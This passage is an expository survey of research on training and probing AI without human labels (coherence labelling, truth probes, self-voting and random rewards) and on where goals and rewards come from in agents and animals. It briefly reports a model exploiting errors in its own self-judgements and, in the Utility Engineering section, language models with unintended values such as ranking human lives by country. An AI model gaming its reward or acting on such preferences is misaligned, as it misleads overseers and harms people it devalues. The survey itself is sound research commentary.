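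Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The contradiction rule allows only one claim in each pair to be true. A model that has learned from human text what "harmless" means can easily predict claims 2 and 4 from each other, so the labels false, true, false, true score highly.

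The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most probable given the other labels, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the result if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a worse result, but less often as it continues, like the random search in the model of children learning about magnets. The model then trains on the labels it has produced.

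| Task (% correct) | Internal coherence | Labels from people or the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Checking mathematical solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 |

In the last task, people were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then used those labels to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

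They then designed a task that the method should fail. They paired poems so that exactly one in each pair mentioned the word "sun", and counted that one as the better poem. The model did no better than guessing. It had a detector for the word, since a language model can certainly find "sun" in a poem, but nothing indicated that this was the detector to use. The subject in Fodor's flurg experiment would have had the same trouble if the experimenter had never told her whether she was right.

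The model might have needed very little information to identify the right standard. If it had 1,000 equally plausible standards for a good poem, choosing one would take about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Ten well-chosen labels could provide that, and so could one sentence saying that poems about the sun are better. In the other tasks, the wording of the question and the model's training on human text had already made the right standard obvious.

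### Looking for truth inside a model

A model might represent whether a statement is true even when it doesn't say so. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find this representation without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A probe reads the model's internal activity for each statement and outputs a probability, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Training changes only the probe, and reduces this error:

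(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an error of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change the error, so training doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to behave as consistently as truth does.

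Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features other than truth satisfy the training objective, and that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent. Suppose every question includes the opinion of a character called Alice. Alice would agree with exactly one statement in each pair of opposite answers, so a probe that detects her agreement can reach zero error even if she is always wrong. As in the proof that photographs alone can't separate a mushroom's age from its wetness, the training data fit more than one answer equally well.

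Later tests support the criticism. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) trained these probes on nine data sets, from 30 random starting points each, and found that the probes didn't work reliably on all nine. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues got 63.0% with the method and 90.9% with their own.

Labels help, but they don't guarantee a general truth detector. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked published probes that had learned from statements labelled true or false. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier using only the wording scored 0.49. But when the probe for a model with 13 billion weights was trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" ones, it got nearly everything backwards, scoring 0.07.

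In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) think that the usual tests have been too easy. They built data sets in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, in which true and false examples were unbalanced, or in which some questions had no well-defined answer. None of the techniques they tried did reliably well on any of these, and combining techniques helped only partly. So researchers can recover a truth-like feature from a model without labels, but they can't yet rely on doing so for questions people can't check, where it would matter most.

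### Why the improvement stops

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) attribute both the successes and the failures of voting to sharpening, in which training makes the model's most popular answer more likely. If training fully adjusts to each round of rewards, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the previous model, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by a fixed number. If the number is 2, an answer that starts at 60% goes to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but He and colleagues prove that it reaches the same end point if the same answer keeps winning the vote. The increase is the same whether or not the answer is right, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

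They tested this on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, voting worked as well as rewards based on the correct answers. Later the votes became more unanimous while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, this happened after about 1,000 steps.

Four rewards for confidence were also tested, and performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Performance declined most slowly with voting and Intuitor's self-certainty.

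He et al. trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training increased the model's confidence in the answer that was already most likely. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 128 or fewer. In one experiment, He and colleagues picked 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. The model learned those wrong answers and still improved on AIME and AMC. The rewards could hardly have taught it any right answers, so the improvement must have come from abilities it already had. The researchers suggest that training the model to favour its most likely answers more strongly helps on other problems, as long as its most likely answers there are already right.

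How long the improvement lasts depends heavily on the starting model. One Llama model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen model by step 200, while another Qwen model with more prior training in reasoning stayed stable throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers.

Several groups have tried to repair the voting method. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a method that accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model to avoid answers that are probably wrong. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when self-made labels are reliable.

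### Rewards from a coin toss

If a model already has an ability, almost any reward might bring it out. When Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in 2025, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises these results and the debate that followed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewarding the format alone, or even wrong answers, also produced significant improvements.

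A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have another source. One possible source is a common training rule called clipping, which limits how much an update can change the probability of each word. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to about 0.024, but a word at 0.85 can rise to 1. Random rewards might therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. For this model, that includes solving problems in the style of computer code, which works well for it.

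Another possible explanation is memorisation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%. The Qwen model had probably seen many of these problems, and on a new test free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. But other researchers think the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and report improvements from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. The differences in set-up make it hard to choose between these explanations. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

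*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effect of the prompt from that of the reward. It trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The results differed sharply, although the rewards were random in both cases. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then happen to strengthen.

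Random rewards don't always work. Shao and colleagues found little or no improvement in Llama and OLMo models, some of which got worse, and the gains they did find largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems. When Intuitor's developers tried random rewards in their own set-up, the model collapsed, while training on confidence remained stable. This suggests that confidence carries some information about which answers are right. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to how a question is formatted, so formatting can change the baseline score from which researchers measure improvement. A large gain for one of these models is therefore weak evidence that a self-made reward taught it anything.

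### Letting a computer run the answer

A model can be trained without human answers and still have its work checked by something outside it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model both invent and solve programming puzzles. In the simplest kind, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The model then has to predict the output without running the program, and gets a reward if its prediction matches. In other puzzles, the model has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.

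The model also gets a reward for inventing useful puzzles. This reward is 1 minus the proportion of its attempts at the puzzle that succeed, so it is 0.75 for a puzzle the model solves in two out of eight attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the reward is zero, because there is little to learn from the puzzle.

Average scores on mathematics and programming tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Average mathematics scores alone rose by 10.9 points for an ordinary 7-billion-weight model and by 15.2 for one specialised in code, although Python had checked only programs. Python's checks are a good example of feedback that teaches an ability its source lacks. Python gets a program's output by carrying out every instruction, whereas the model has to learn to work it out by reasoning about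 the program.

Unlike voting, running the program is a check that doesn't change with the model. It exposes a mistake even when all 64 solutions contain it and a vote would approve it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check with an outside tool to TTRL. This can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining more votes in each round.

A model may also be able to check its own work when checking is easier than solving. He et al. gave models a puzzle that involved combining numbers to reach a target. A model trained on its own judgements of its solutions improved far more than one trained on confidence. After about 200 steps the judgements became less accurate, apparently because the model was exploiting mistakes in them, but their accuracy then recovered.

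### Is the target new?

The best evidence that voting adds something new comes from a comparison with the original model's own votes. If training only taught a model to give its majority answer every time, it could never beat that majority. But He and colleagues report that the majority of 1,024 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of the problems in one test, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (They name the test as AIME 2024, but the trained score is identical to the one that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, so it probably comes from there.)

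This does show that the model came to solve problems it would previously have got wrong even with a vote over a thousand attempts. It doesn't contradict the sharpening proof, which assumes that each question's most popular answer stays the same. That assumption can fail in practice because the same weights produce the answers to every question, so a habit strengthened on one problem, such as checking arithmetic, can change the most popular answer to another.

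That is a real gain in ability, but it depended on ability the model already had. On enough questions, the model was already more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one, or the votes would have trained it towards wrong answers. In terms of the five-step argument, the producer of the signal did detect the target, if unreliably, and had learned to do so from human text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) takes a similar view of methods like the one Wen and colleagues used, treating the labelling as unsupervised but the whole process, including the earlier training, as semi-supervised.

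So these experiments mostly refine a target the model already has, and they can't show how a learner gets its first one. Absolute Zero comes closer because running code in Python can correct errors that all the model's attempts share, but its models were trained on human programs before they wrote their own. AlphaZero remains the better example of learning a skill from an outside check, since it started from random weights.

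## Where rewards and goals come from

AlphaZero learned on its own which chess positions are strong, but its designers set its goal of winning. If they had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, the same program would have learned to lose, using much the same knowledge of the board. Since knowledge of what moves lead to can serve opposite goals, goals seem to need a source beyond what a system needs to learn concepts.

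### Goals as summaries of reward

In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) argue by elimination that reward, the most primitive form of value, is the basic source of an agent's own goals. They rule out labels because a teacher outside the agent has to supply them, and the statistics of the agent's inputs because these "can not tell about a desire or value". In their view, a goal is an abstraction that describes what a lower-level reward system already favours, rather than something that creates a desire.

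Rolf and Asada define goals narrowly, as sets of world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. A sunny day is a wish rather than a goal, because the agent can't bring it about. "More reward" isn't a goal either, because no state counts as having reached it.

An agent also has to register what its action achieved, which Rolf and Asada call self-detection. Someone who wants a sandwich needs to notice whether they now have one. They argue that an agent must learn its goals and its self-detection together, because it can only compare the two if both use the same coordinates. Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, looks for functions that explain the rewards an agent has received:

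r(c,a) = −||h(c) − f(a)||² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

In this formula, c is the context, a the action and r the reward. The function h turns the context into a goal, f turns the action into an outcome, and the double bars denote the distance between them. Suppose a mushroom lies 5 cm to the right, so h(c) = 5, and the agent moves its hand 3 cm to the right, so f(a) = 3. The first term is then −(5 − 3)² = −4. It would be 0 if the hand reached the mushroom. The other two terms account for anything that depends only on the context or only on the action, such as the effort of moving.

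The agent receives c, a and r, but not h or f. In one version of the method, h and f start out random, and the agent adjusts all the functions in small steps to reduce its error in predicting the reward. Once f is roughly right, each movement also provides a labelled example of which action leads to which outcome. The agent can then use ordinary supervised learning to work out how to reach its goals.

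Rolf and Asada prove that such functions exist for any continuous reward function, to any desired accuracy. I̶n̶ ̶o̶n̶e̶ ̶r̶e̶s̶p̶e̶c̶t̶ this is too general.

Suppose r = 2ca, where c is positive, so that a larger action always earns more. This reward can be written as a distance term, −(c − a)², plus the leftover terms c² + a², which makes c the goal. But an agent that maximises this reward will overshoot c whenever it can. With c = 1, an action of 1 earns 2 and an action of 5 earns 10. The same reward also equals −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4, which makes 2c the goal. Rolf and Asada choose the version with the smallest leftover terms, which is the first one here, but by their own definition this agent has no goal, only a preference for larger actions. The formula identifies a real goal only if the leftover terms don't outweigh the distance term.

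### Learning to reach without a reward for reaching

Rolf and Asada first applied the method to 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page on a single day in 2011. The context was 116 yes-or-no facts about the visitor, the action was featuring one of 49 articles, and the reward was a click. With goals described by five numbers, the method's choices earned an estimated 2.25 times as many clicks as random choices. A standard method needed eight numbers to exceed 2.15 times. The leftover term for the articles alone reached 2.06 times without any goals, because some articles are more popular than others. The goals still carried useful information, since the method did equally well without that term. But Yahoo didn't disclose what the 116 facts meant, so nobody could tell what the goals were about.

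Unlike the clicks, the reward in the second experiment did not define a task. A simulated arm with three joints moved in a small image that also contained an object. After each movement, a program calculated the reward as the amount of visual contrast that would fit into the agent's field of view at the most interesting spot. Nothing in this program could recognise reaching. The context consisted of the object's position, the hand's previous position and two random numbers.

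The arm still learned to reach for the object. A hand and an object close together provide more contrast than either does alone, so bringing the hand to the object earned the highest rewards. In five runs of a million movements each, the agent's goals came to encode the object's position with an error of about 0.05, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. Its self-detection encoded the hand's position with an error of about 0.2. By the end of the runs, the hand touched the object every time.

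The reward was therefore much simpler than the goal, like the mover rule from which a model learned about hands. But Rolf and Asada also gave the agent the coordinates of the hand and the object rather than the raw image, and they decided that a goal should consist of two numbers. The agent had to discover which coordinates mattered and how they related to its movements, but it didn't have to discover that the scene contained a hand and an object.

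### Can statistics contain a goal?

The premise that statistics can't yield a goal seems half right. Imagine a lizard whose body is usually at 35 degrees. A mechanism that learned this average and acted to restore it would have a goal whose target came entirely from statistics. But a mechanism that acted to get as far as possible from the average could have learned from the same data. Statistics can specify which state a goal concerns, but something else has to make the system move towards that state rather than away from it.

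The premise is even weaker when the data come from agents that already have goals. Suppose a learner predicts what a forager will do next and then carries out its own predictions. If it has learned well enough, it will take the ridge when the path floods, without ever receiving a reward. By the usual test it then has a goal, because it corrects its course. But the forager had the goal first, so the data contained it, much as a sentence calling the death cap poisonous contains a label.

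Reward is therefore not the only possible source of a particular agent's goals. But to explain where goals first came from, we still need to explain what pushes a system in one direction rather than another when it has nobody to imitate.

### Rewards that evolved

An animal's brain generates its own reward signals, and evolution shaped the parts that do so. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated this process with agents that each learned from a fixed reward function during their lifetime. A program compared reward functions across lifetimes by the average *fitness* of the agents that used them, where fitness stands for reproductive success.

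In one experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every time step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on hunger and thirst. The best one was as follows:

| State of the agent | Reward |
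|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent was thus better off if it wasn't also thirsty, although water had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was large, some agents drank so often that they hardly ate. The water's location differed between worlds, so the reward function couldn't specify it and each agent had to learn it.

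In a second experiment, agents could find food only by opening boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of an agent's 20,000 time steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it, while agents with rewards based only on fitness still had to learn.

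These agents needed detectors only for hunger, thirst and boxes, and no part of them detected fitness. However, a program outside them counted every meal and used the counts to choose the best of 3,240 reward functions. That choice supplied little information, less than 12 bits, but the program was still a detector of fitness, the quantity being maximised.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that no one defines a fitness function in nature, and that fitness emerges as replicators survive and reproduce. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation that is closer to nature in this respect. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent, and no program ranks the agents. Instead, an agent's age and energy determine its chances of dying or having a child. Rewards for eating evolved from random starting values, but rewards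 for movement also sometimes became strongly positive, which made agents wastefully active. Selection doesn't need a detector for fitness, because an animal's death from starvation is part of what low fitness is, not a measurement of it.

We can also make fitness the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) rewards an agent for each living relative, in proportion to how many genes they share. A simulation program can calculate this reward because it can read every agent's genes, which an animal can't do. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be much of a disadvantage for the animal, because agents rewarded for useful intermediate steps often did better than agents rewarded for fitness alone.

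### Keeping the body steady

Thirst is an example of a more general source of reward, the regulation of the body. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that all behaviour ultimately serves to reduce drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that animals learn to do whatever reduces them. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned a similar idea into a formula in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). In the simplest version, the reward is how much closer the body gets to a set point. If the set point is 37 degrees and basking warms an animal from 35 to 36, the distance falls from 2 to 1 and the reward is 1. If the animal's body is already at 38 degrees, warming it further earns a negative reward. Computing this reward requires measuring body temperature and comparing it with the set point, but it doesn't require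 recognising the sunny rock where the animal basks.

Bodily needs can't explain every reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues report in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross electrified grids to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much of an association between exploring and food. Exploration also stays rewarding without further pairing with food, whereas a learned reward normally fades. Both facts count against the explanation Hull's followers could give, that the animals had learned to associate exploring with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in its own right.

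### An executive without a homunculus

An animal must also keep its goal in mind while pursuing it, and decide what else to remember. Psychologists often assigned both jobs to a "central executive", which is a homunculus. Thomas Hazy, Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly tried to replace it with simpler parts in *Banishing the homunculus* (2006).

Their model has to respond to a stream of digits and letters. If the last digit was 1, it should look out for an A followed by an X. If the last digit was 2, it should look out for a B followed by a Y. It therefore has to remember the digit for a long time and each letter only briefly. The model works roughly like this:

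1. Several groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can each store one item.
2. For each group, the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, either open a gate, so that the group stores the current item, or keep it closed, so that the group holds on to what it has.
3. The model responds, and receives a reward if the response is right.
4. A better result than expected causes a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the recent gating decisions. A worse one causes a dip, which weakens them.

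At first, the gates open more or less at random. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* explains that the basal ganglia learn what to remember through the same kind of learning they use to learn which actions are rewarding. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* describes the gating of memories and of movements as a common set of operations. None of these parts understands the task, so the model passes Dennett's test.

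It is less certain whether the brain works this way. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* found no increase in activity in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, when people opened the gate to working memory. Activity increased mainly in a network of frontal and parietal regions. This is evidence against the model, but it isn't decisive because the study's comparisons don't fully capture the kind of gating the model proposes.

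Even if the model is right, it explains how a brain can pursue a task without an inner controller, but not where the task came from. In the simulations, a program has the correct response built in and delivers the reward. An animal would need one of the evolved rewards instead.

### Rewarding surprise

Could a reward work without specifying any task? Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agent predicts what will follow from its action, and its reward is the prediction error:

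reward = ||predicted features − actual features||²

The features are a compressed description of the screen. In one version, they came from a network with fixed random weights. In another, they came from a network that had learned to work out which action the agent took between two screens. Learning this task favours features the agent can control.

The researchers used the game scores only for evaluation. Agents with the learned features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with the random features did so in 70%. In Breakout, the player hits a ball at a wall of bricks to break them. The pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as more are broken, so curiosity led the agent to break bricks. Losing restored the familiar full wall, which was easy to predict, so the agent also learned to stay alive.

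Training programs normally signal when a game has ended. Burda and colleagues removed this hidden source of supervision to make their test fair, treating death as just another change of scene. In some games, the signal provides most of the information an agent needs to play well. For example, an agent that gets +1 for every step before the game ends can reach a high score in Breakout.

They also suggest that seeking novelty often leads to points partly because game designers lead players towards new things. When exploration had little to do with points, or the agent explored inefficiently, a curious agent could do worse than a random one, as in Ice Hockey.

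An agent rewarded for prediction error can be drawn to things it can never learn to predict. Suppose a television shows black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. The error for an ordinary corridor falls to zero as the agent gets to know it, so the television eventually becomes the best source of reward. Burda and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in a maze where the agent could control a television and keep earning reward without making progress. Some researchers instead reward the *reduction* in error, which would be zero for the television once the agent had learned to predict 0.5.

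### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats prediction error as a penalty rather than a reward. According to his free-energy principle, living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Critics objected that the best way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Animals don't do this, so avoiding prediction error can't be their only drive.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects to be fed and active would be very surprised to starve in the dark. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to being well fed and 0.01 to starving. Its surprise is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, when it starves, but about 0.01 bits when it is well fed. So it should leave the room and look for food.

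The reply works only if experience can't change these expectations. An animal that learned all its expectations from its inputs would, after long enough in the dark, come to expect starvation and have no reason to leave. An expectation of food that persists however often it fails is a set point, like the body's normal temperature of 37°C. Later versions of the theory also favour actions that reduce uncertainty. This would make an animal switch on the light, but it doesn't explain why the animal would leave a room it already knows thoroughly.

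Friston and his co-authors can explain why animals avoid dark rooms only by assuming innate expectations that act as goals. An agent that seeks surprise and an animal that avoids it might have identical models of the world. The data can't determine whether surprise should be a reward or a penalty, so that choice has to come from designers or evolution.

### Skills and goals of an agent's own making

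Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues tried a different reward without a task in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), known as DIAYN. At the start of each episode, a program draws a skill number z at random. The agent then acts in a way that depends on z, while a second network, q, tries to work out z from the state s that the agent is in. The agent's reward is

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If q gives the right skill a probability of only 0.25, the reward is 0. If it gives it 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25 = 1.28. The agent therefore does best if each skill takes it to states that the other skills don't reach.

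At first the skills are not distinct, so neither network can tell them apart. Small accidental differences help q predict the skill, and the reward then increases those differences. Simulated robots learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. In several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task, although the robot had never received the task's reward.

But this reward can be as high for falling over in a recognisable way as for walking. The researchers could encourage skills that travel to different places by letting q use only the robot's position, which is another choice about which differences matter. The skill number is also drawn at random, so the agent learns things it can do but has no reason to do one rather than another.

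In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), Ashvin Nair, Vitchyr Pong and colleagues came closer to agents that set their own goals. A network first learned to turn camera images into compressed descriptions, without using labels. The robot then drew a random description as its goal and got more reward the closer the description of its current image came to it. This reward is nearly the distance term in Rolf and Asada's formula, except that the statistics of unlabelled images, rather than rewards, determine the possible goals. A built-in rule to approach whichever description the robot draws turns that description into an actual goal.

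*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves reward functions without a target task. Each reward is a short program with its own agent that trains on it. One language model examines the whole population and suggests what kind of reward to try next, and another writes the code. A reward survives only if its own agent scores higher on it than every other agent in the population and beats random behaviour. This eliminates rewards that are too hard to learn in the time available.

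One test environment was a card table with nine possible actions and no rules for winning. Across this and three simulated-robot environments, the final agents were on average 1.8 times as diverse as agents from a version without the first language model. Bolouri and colleagues also trained a controller to choose among 15 of the finished card agents in ten new tasks. After 10,000 practice games, the controller did better than agents trained from scratch for 20,000 games, though this comparison doesn't count the 15 agents' earlier training.

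The survival rule doesn't specify which goals are worthwhile, but the language models had learned from people who play cards and write reward functions. Researchers could replace the language models with random changes to the code to find out how much of the variety came from those people. Bolouri and colleagues avoided random changes because they often produce programs that don't work.

### A proposal to evolve the learning signals

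In all of these systems, people decide what the agent learns from and when. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a three-part architecture in which the machine would make those decisions. System A learns by observing, for example by predicting video. System B learns by acting and receiving rewards. System M controls the other two by switching them between learning and acting, selecting their data, and giving them targets and internal rewards.

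System M sets the learning signals using three kinds of information. Some is about the learning itself, such as prediction errors and confidence. Some comes from the body, such as pain or low energy. The rest comes from innate detectors for things that matter to the species, such as faces or approaching objects. Dupoux and colleagues note that most of these signals are simple to compute.

System M doesn't learn during the agent's lifetime. Dupoux and colleagues suggest using simulated evolution to set its rules and the starting states of the other two systems. In an inner loop, an agent lives and learns in a simulated world. In an outer loop, a fitness function scores the agent's whole life, and the evolutionary search adjusts the inherited settings. Engineers would write only the fitness function and the simulated worlds.

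This is Singh and colleagues' experiment on a much larger scale, and it still needs the same detector, a fitness function that registers whatever the engineers count as success. That function doesn't have to include curiosity or faces, just as the count of meals didn't include thirst. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accuse them of merely moving the problem from development to evolution, and they offer only "speculative remarks" about how the first learning biases arose. Moving the problem is still worthwhile if selection can build such biases from simple beginnings, and the evolved rewards suggest, on a small scale, that it can.

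Nobody has built the full system, and Dupoux and colleagues think broad autonomous learning is probably decades away. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so it might need millions of simulated lives. Dupoux and colleagues also warn that evolved signals can stop promoting the fitness they once served, as happens in addiction. An engineer who chose the fitness function would therefore not be choosing the agent's goals directly.

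### Preferences that nobody specified

Language models may already have preferences that their developers didn't choose. Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then looked for values for the outcomes that would explain the choices. They treated each value as varying around an average. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1, each with a variance of 1, the language model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

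A single scale of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the values were ones no developer would have asked for. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that human lives were worth more in some countries than in others.

The main criticism is that forcing a model to choose can create the appearance of a preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to questions about values can change considerably with small changes in how a question is presented. A coherent scale could therefore partly result from how the questions were asked. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the order of the options, and counted a model that always picked the first one as indifferent, but order is only one of many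 influences on an answer.

What a model does is better evidence of its preferences than what it says. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose between topics, sometimes with a cost or a reward attached. The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, though more closely for some models than for others. Their answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers reworded the instructions. The results suggest that some models have fairly stable preferences in some settings, but not that they have one consistent set of values.

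A preference that no developer specified may still have come from people. These models learned from text by people who wanted things and argued for them, and most were then trained on human judgements of their answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar values, which would make sense if the models had learned those values from much the same text. A model that values lives in some countries more than in others may have learned this from how often and how sympathetically people write about deaths in each country, even if hardly any of those writers would have endorsed the preference.

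## How a goal attaches to a learned concept

A language model that values lives in one country more than lives in another must have internal patterns of activity that represent lives and countries, and its preference must connect to those patterns. Training formed them, and no developer chose where in the network they would form. Some animal goals must also connect to learned concepts. A sensor in the blood can signal thirst, but no sensor detects friendship or honesty, so if people care about their friends, something must connect their motivation to a concept they learned after birth.

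Attaching a goal to a learned concept is difficult because the concept's location in the network can change between training runs. Depending on the random starting weights, the best face detector may be unit 17 in one run and unit 4,302 in the next, or many units may detect faces jointly. So a designer who wanted every such network to seek out faces couldn't attach a reward to unit 17 in advance.

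### Turner's argument about the genome

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner applied this difficulty to people in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People learn concepts such as *death* during their lives, probably in a cortex whose connections start out random.
2. The location of such a concept in the brain, and the pattern of activity that stands for it, therefore differ from person to person.
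3. A genetically hardwired circuit that became active whenever someone thought about death would need this location and pattern in advance.
4. So the genome can't directly specify such a circuit.
5. So the fear of death, and many other values and biases, must come from simpler inherited machinery, such as rewards and general learning rules.

By the same reasoning, no inherited circuit can directly detect that someone is thinking about their family, seeking power or dealing with a person of higher status. Genes still influence every thought indirectly by helping to build the brain, just as a training program influences everything a network learns. The argument is also consistent with inherited circuits that respond to the senses, because the cells that carry signals from the retina have predictable positions. A circuit attached to them could detect cute faces and trigger a reward.

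One objection is that concepts might form at predictable distances from one another, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further along. An inherited circuit could then locate *person* by its position relative to *edge*. Turner answers that people who are blind from birth have very differently organised brains, so the circuit would miss the concept, yet they still care about other people. This is good evidence against a fixed anatomical position but weaker evidence against other ways of finding the concept, since two brains with different layouts might still relate *person* to *voice* and *help* in the same way.

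A commenter on the essay suggested that the genome could specify a concept by examples. It might encode the equivalent of ten compressed pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, a mechanism could reactivate those pictures and attach a reward to whichever neuron responded most strongly. Turner accepts that this is possible in principle, but compares it to engineering proposals that sound plausible and then fail in practice. He first put his subjective probability that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

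Another criticism comes from behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences account for differences between people. *The heritability of human values* uses findings from this field against shard theory, the account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. But heritability doesn't require a detector. Mathematical ability is heritable, and the genome presumably contains no detector for algebra. Genes could affect values by changing how quickly someone learns or how strongly they respond to a particular reward.

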